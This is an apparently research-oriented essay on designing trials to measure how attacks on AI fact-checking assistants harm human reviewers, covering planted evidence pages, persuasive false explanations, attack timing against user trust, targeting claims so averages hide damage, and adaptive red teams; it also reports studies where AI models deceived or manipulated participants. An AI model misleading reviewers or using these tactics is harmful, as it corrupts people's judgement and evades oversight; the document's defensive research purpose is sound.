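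The study compared each team's later rounds only with its own earlier ones, and no team played all 25 rounds with an honest assistant, so tiredness may explain some of the decline. The players also learned the right answer after every round. They gave the AI fewer points as they saw it fail, but by then it had already hurt their performance. Someone checking a post about bus fares rarely gets that feedback and might keep trusting a dishonest assistant for much longer.

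### What to measure

Six measures cover most of what an attacker might change.

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Unaided accuracy | Share of claims that reviewers judge correctly without the assistant |
| Team accuracy | Share of claims that reviewers judge correctly with the assistant |
| Over-reliance | Share of the assistant's wrong verdicts that reviewers accept |
| Under-reliance | Share of the assistant's right verdicts that reviewers reject |
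| Time taken | Minutes per claim, including time spent reading sources |
| Abstentions | Share of claims on which reviewers decline to give a verdict |

Researchers need to take the last five measurements with and without an attack and compare them to find the attack's effects. An attack can also change unaided accuracy if planted pages turn up in reviewers' own searches.

Every trial needs an unaided group that judges the same claims, partly because a reviewer who accepts a wrong verdict might have made the same mistake alone. If 60% of reviewers with the assistant accept a false "supported" verdict, and 30% of unaided reviewers also think the claim is true, the assistant is responsible for about half of the errors.

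Abstentions need their own column because counting them as mistakes and leaving them out both make accuracy misleading. If a reviewer declines to judge 40 claims out of 100 and is right about 54 of the other 60, their accuracy is 54% with abstentions counted as mistakes and 90% with abstentions left out. An attacker who wants claims to go unanswered would benefit from those 40 abstentions. Operation Overload's operators would benefit from a longer time per claim, even if every verdict was right.

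Trust ratings, which the trust miscalibration gap is based on, can't replace these measures, because people may like an assistant that misleads them. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot argue for or against a conspiracy theory that each participant was unsure about. People rated its arguments 4.11 out of 5 when it promoted the theory and 3.84 when it debunked it. Participants had picked theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot may have had the advantage of agreeing with them when it promoted the theory.

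It also helps to record what people do next, such as whether they would publish or share the claim. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures behaviour as well as belief, and compares both with a group that had no AI. It counts people who changed sides separately from those who became surer of a view they already leaned towards. A simple accuracy score would miss the second group. An editor who goes from 55% to 95% sure that fares have doubled gives the same verdict, but is much less likely to phone the transit agency to check.

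### A worked example with two verdicts

Suppose every claim is either true or false, and reviewers working alone judge 70% of them correctly. With an assistant, they accept 95% of its correct verdicts and 60% of its wrong ones. Since there are only two possible verdicts, they reach the right answer on the 40% of wrong verdicts they reject.

team accuracy = (AI accuracy × 0.95) + (AI error rate × 0.40)

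If the assistant is right 90% of the time, team accuracy is 85.5% + 4% = 89.5%, much better than the reviewers do alone. If an attack reduces the assistant's accuracy to 50%, team accuracy is 47.5% + 20% = 67.5%, and the reviewers would do slightly better without the assistant.

A right verdict raises the reviewers' accuracy from 70% to 95%, a gain of 25 points, and a wrong one lowers it to 40%, a loss of 30. The assistant therefore breaks even when it is right 30/55 of the time, or about 54.5%. An attacker would have to turn more than a third of all verdicts from right to wrong to make reviewers less accurate on average with this assistant than without it.

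That changes if the attack also makes the wrong verdicts more convincing. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) found that detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed people's beliefs the most. An attacker who can influence the explanation could aim for that style. The table shows team accuracy if reviewers accept more of the wrong verdicts and the same share of right ones.

| Wrong verdicts accepted | Team accuracy, AI right 90% of the time | Team accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | Break-even AI accuracy |
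|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 89.5% | 67.5% | 54.5% |
| 80% | 87.5% | 57.5% | 66.7% |
| 95% | 86.0% | 50.0% | 72.2% |

Persuasive wording does little harm when the assistant is rarely wrong. If it raises reviewers' acceptance of wrong verdicts from 60% to 80%, it lowers accuracy by two percentage points when the assistant is right 90% of the time, and by ten points when it is right half the time. Poisoned evidence makes the assistant wrong more often, so a test that tries poisoned evidence and persuasive explanations separately would underestimate the harm from an attacker who uses both. In the bottom row of the table, reviewers accept right and wrong verdicts equally often, so their judgement adds nothing.

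The example allows only two verdicts. With a third, a reviewer could reject an incorrect verdict of "supported" and settle on "not enough evidence", which is also wrong. The example also ignores that reviewers might become warier after seeing a few mistakes, and it assumes that they would be right 70% of the time on every kind of claim, which is unlikely.

Si and colleagues' experiment shows how much that last assumption matters. GPT-3.5's explanations raised people's accuracy from 61% to 87% on claims that the model got right, and lowered it from 49% to 35% on claims that it got wrong. The gain was 26 points and the loss 14, so the break-even accuracy was only 35%. The loss was small because people did badly on those claims even without the explanations. An attacker could target claims that people would normally get right 61% of the time. If false explanations lowered accuracy on those claims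 to 35% too, the loss would be 26 points and the break-even accuracy would be 50%.

### Why average scores hide a targeted attack

Suppose the assistant in the worked example checks 1,000 claims in a month and gets 900 right. An attacker makes it get ten chosen claims wrong, nine of which it would otherwise have judged correctly. Team accuracy on those ten claims falls from 89.5% to 40%. Over all 1,000 claims, however, team accuracy falls only from 89.5% to 89.0%, and the assistant's own accuracy from 90% to 89.1%. Chance alone could easily move the monthly figure by a full point, so nobody watching the average would notice the attack.

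A benchmark score estimates how often an assistant is right about a claim drawn at random from a collection, but attackers pick the claims that matter to them. They do best with claims that reviewers know little about and on which the assistant has little other evidence. The score also gives a claim that decides an election the same weight as a trivial one.

He et al. deal with this by reporting results only for the claims under attack. How far a newsroom's accuracy falls depends on how many claims attackers target, so a 46% success rate on targeted claims doesn't mean a 46-point drop.

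A trial should report accuracy on the targeted claims, on similar claims that nobody targeted, and on all claims together. Accuracy on the untargeted claims would show whether an attack also caused errors beyond its target. For example, pages planted to show that Harbourton's bus fares have doubled might also mislead the assistant about tram fares there.

### When the attack happens

Most experiments treat each judgement separately, but a reviewer who catches one bad verdict from the AI may treat the next one differently. *Position* (Fan et al., 2025) makes this its main argument. An attack that fools the AI can still fail, because a person may override its verdict. Whether they do depends on how the AI has performed so far, as well as on their self-confidence, the risk, the difficulty of the task and the time available.

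The paper models a person's trust in the AI as a running score. Each experience with the AI moves the score up or down, older experiences count for less, and the person follows the AI only while the score stays above a threshold. In a simulation of ten tasks, with an AI that was right 80% of the time and a person who was right 90% of the time, the most damaging plan used only two attacks, because more attacks made the simulated person stop following the AI. The two attacks did the most damage at the beginning and the end, because the honest answers in between restored trust.

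Fan and colleagues also work out when an attacker should use a single attack. An attack on the first task makes the person lose trust and do the remaining tasks alone, but if the attacker waits until the last task, the person follows the AI until then. Waiting is therefore better for the attacker if people are more accurate than the AI, as they assume in their main simulation.

In fact-checking, the assistant may well be more accurate than the reviewer, and then the advice reverses. Suppose the assistant is right 90% of the time, the reviewer alone is right 70% of the time, and a single attack always works. In this model, attacking the last of ten claims leads to an average of 1.9 wrong judgements, with 0.9 from the assistant's ordinary errors and one from the attack. Attacking the first leads to 3.7, because the reviewer then stops using the assistant and makes 2.7 mistakes alone. Real people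 don't gain and lose trust so abruptly, but the example shows why a trial should vary the timing of attacks and keep recording after they stop.

The people in the model are imaginary, and Fan and colleagues say that its fixed rules for updating trust are too simple. The model also assumes that attacks can't affect a person's own judgement, which is reasonable when a doctored stop sign fools a self-driving car but not its driver. This assumption fails for poisoned evidence, because a reviewer who stops trusting the assistant and searches the web may find the same planted page.

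### Four groups and the same claims

A trial could randomly assign reviewers to four groups. All would judge the same claims and have an ordinary search engine, so that the benefits of search aren't mistaken for benefits of the assistant.

| Group | What reviewers get |
|---|---|
| Unaided | The claim |
| Clean assistant | The claim, with a verdict, an explanation and genuine sources |
| Attacked assistant | The claim, with a verdict, an explanation and sources that include planted ones |
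| Attacked evidence only | The claim and the same sources as the third group, without a verdict or explanation |

Comparing the first two groups shows how much the assistant helps under normal conditions, and comparing the second and third shows how much the attack harms reviewers' performance. Comparing the first and third shows whether reviewers under attack would do better without the assistant.

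The fourth group tests whether hiding the verdict protects people. Raters at Google DeepMind did better on difficult sentences when they saw evidence alone, but that evidence was genuine, and poisoned evidence might remove the advantage. A fifth group with clean evidence and no verdict would help researchers tell whether the fourth group did badly because of the planted pages or because reading documents is hard.

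The planted pages should exist only in a private copy of the search results, so that they can't mislead anyone outside the trial. However, a careful reviewer who looks up a planted site on the open web will find no trace of it and may become suspicious for a reason that wouldn't exist in a real attack. *GPE*, the test collection by Wang and colleagues, could supply some of the material. It maps which pieces of evidence depend on the same source, so researchers could test whether reviewers notice when five pages rely on one source.

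False claims about local matters such as bus fares are safer to use in a trial than false claims about medicines. But a trial limited to bus fares would mostly test people on a subject they know nothing about, and might overstate the danger for claims they know well. Researchers could include harmless claims that range from familiar to obscure, and use the unaided group's accuracy to measure how hard each one is. Asking every reviewer to guess before consulting the assistant would show more about what each person knows, but committing to an answer might change how they respond to the assistant.

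### How many people a realistic trial needs

Attacks are rare in ordinary use, but participants who see as many false verdicts as those in Fan and colleagues' study of explanations are likely to become suspicious. An experiment with fewer attacks is more realistic but requires far more participants.

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a fall in team accuracy on the targeted claims from 67.5% to 57.5%. By a standard calculation, they need about 360 independent judgements of those claims in each group. If each person judges 20 claims, that takes 18 people per group when all 20 are targets, but 180 when only two are. The real numbers would be higher, because judgements by the same person or about the same claim tend to be similar.

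A study can afford to recruit several hundred members of the public, but not several hundred professional fact-checkers. RealTiCheck's trial had seven. Professionals could instead take part for a few weeks during their normal work, after agreeing that a few of the assistant's results would contain planted material, without being told which. One editor would know which ones and would stop any false verdict from being published. The professionals could also phone officials and ask colleagues, which are among their best defences and aren't possible in an online survey.

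A study should report results for professionals and the public separately. If the attack halves the public's accuracy and leaves the professionals' unchanged, a combined average would understate the effect on the public and overstate it for professionals.

### An attacker who adapts

A fixed set of planted pages tests only attacks that are already known. In a more demanding trial, researchers would hire a team to play the attacker, with a written threat model. The team might read the assistant's public answers, plant up to five pages per claim, and rewrite those pages after each round. The researchers would then report how accuracy changes from round to round. Operators need these results because a defence that works in the first round may fail by the third, though it may still be useful.

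Each group of reviewers should also face an attack designed to mislead it. If attackers write pages only to fool the assistant, reviewers who see evidence without a verdict will look safer than they are. A separate attacker should try to mislead those reviewers directly.

Trials of this kind can also test defences. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) tested an interface that points out manipulative tactics while someone is talking to a manipulative AI agent. People's beliefs moved towards the agent's goal by 15.3 points on a 100-point scale without these warnings and by 3.3 points with them. For fact-checking, researchers would also need to test such warnings beside an honest assistant, because a warning that makes people resist everything would replace over-reliance with under-reliance.

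### Which sources people opened

Accuracy alone doesn't explain why an attack worked. In Harbourton, three reviewers might all accept the false claim that fares have doubled. The first might open no sources, the second might open only the planted page, and the third might open both the planted page and the genuine fare table but believe the planted page. Showing the sources more prominently might help the first reviewer, and a warning that the sources conflict might help the second. The third probably needs to know who published each page.

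Logs of which documents people open, in what order and for how long would distinguish these cases. Warren and colleagues used such logs to show that people opened fewer documents when they also had an explanation. But a log can't show whether somebody understood a page they opened, so it helps to ask people afterwards what they based their judgment on.

A study should record what people do in the same way in every group. *Althea* (Churina, Jaidka and colleagues, 2026) logged what people did inside its fact-checking assistant, but relied on self-reports in the two groups that didn't use it. People may forget pages they opened or describe what they think they should have done.

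### Testing people again without the assistant

Churina and colleagues also provide a model for a delayed test. They enrolled 961 Americans. One group got Althea's verdict and its sources, and another used Althea to explore evidence without getting a verdict. A third group checked claims with their own web searches, and a fourth read unrelated news. Ten days later, those who returned judged, without help, claims they had not seen before.

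| Group | Accuracy in the first session | Accuracy on new claims ten days later |
|---|---|---|
| Althea, with a verdict | 84.0% | 60.8% |
| Althea, without a verdict | 83.5% | 58.7% |
| Own web searches | 73.2% | 77.1% |
| Unrelated news | 59.1% | 61.4% |

Althea helped people a lot while they had it, but they learned nothing measurable from it. Without it, they did no worse than people who had read unrelated news, so there is no sign that it damaged their skills. Showing only the evidence and withholding the verdict made no difference to how much people learned.

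The result for people who did their own searches is much less certain, though it looks impressive. Churina and colleagues recruited that group later instead of assigning people to it at random. Only 45.8% of its members came back, compared with 67% to 75% in the other groups, and those who returned may have been the most motivated. The group also scored higher without tools than it had while searching, on different claims. Practice at searching seems unlikely to account for the whole increase.

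Testing people on claims they have already seen is less informative, because repetition can make a claim seem true (the illusory truth effect). Accuracy on repeated claims fell from about 85% to 58% in both Althea groups, so many people didn't retain the corrections.

A trial that includes an attack should test participants on new claims and measure discernment, because people who learn that the assistant deceived them might become better at spotting falsehoods or might start to doubt everything.

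### Telling people what was false

Researchers who plant false evidence have to correct it afterwards. Experiments by Costello and colleagues suggest that such corrections can work. In the first, a version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers then told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below where it had started. A second experiment with the standard GPT-4o gave a similar result.

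Participants gave those final ratings at the end of the same session, so the ratings don't show how long the correction lasts. Some people may also have lowered their rating because they had just learned that the conversation was a trick. A lower rating isn't always more accurate, either. Participants in a Harbourton trial, for example, should leave knowing that the card fare rose by 40% and that the price of a paper ticket did double.

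Debriefing complicates the later test. Churina and colleagues explained the purpose of their study after each session but didn't reveal which claims were true, so that people's later answers would reflect what they remembered. Withholding the answers would be much harder to justify if the researchers had planted a falsehood. Researchers who plant one should correct it before anyone leaves, use new claims to test skill ten days later, and add a question about the corrected claim to see whether the correction lasted.

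### Simulated users

All this is slow and expensive, and it involves deceiving people. A cheaper option is to have language models play the reviewers. Researchers could try thousands of combinations of claims, planted pages and screen layouts overnight without misleading anyone.

There is some evidence that simulated users can stand in for real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) compared the two on mathematics tutoring and document writing, using 909 conversations between people and AI. When the simulators had profiles describing a person's background and how they write messages, their ratings of AI assistants correlated at about 0.7 with human ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. In *Learning to Lie*, language models that saw the teams' recorded answers and discussions divided the points about as well as the players had, and the attack reduced their scores too. But the models saw a replay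 of an attack aimed at people, so the attacker wasn't adapting to them.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared real and simulated customers of AI shopping agents. The agents' success rate varied by up to nine points depending on which model played the customer. Tests with simulated customers underestimated the agents' performance on hard tasks and overestimated it on moderately difficult ones. The simulations were worst at standing in for speakers of African American and Indian English, so a trial that relied on them could miss problems that affect particular groups.

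Wang and Hu (2026), in *Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?*, tested whether language models rely on an AI's answers as people do. They took an earlier study in which 50 people saw the beginning of an AI's answer and chose either to rely on it or to look the answer up, and put the same questions to several language models. When the AI sounded sure of itself, people relied on it 83% to 90% of the time, depending on the subject, and a small model called Phi did so at a similar rate, 86% to 99%. When the AI sounded unsure, people relied on it only 6% to 15% of the time, while Phi still did so 66% to 93% of the time.

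When asked in a different way, the best simulator was off by 22.5 points on average. Its estimates of how reliance differed between subjects were less accurate than assuming no difference. Another model ranked the 15 combinations of subject and wording nearly as people did, but was off by 31 points on average. Simulators may therefore be better at suggesting which conditions to test than at predicting how people will behave in them. Wang and Hu used fairly small open models and a single human study, and today's best models might do better.

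An error of that size could reverse the conclusion of a trial. In the worked example, reviewers accept 60% of wrong verdicts, and an attack that cuts the assistant's accuracy to 50% leaves them less accurate than they would be alone. If simulated reviewers accepted 22.5 points fewer of the wrong verdicts, the estimated team accuracy would be about 79% instead of 67.5%, and the newsroom would keep using the assistant.
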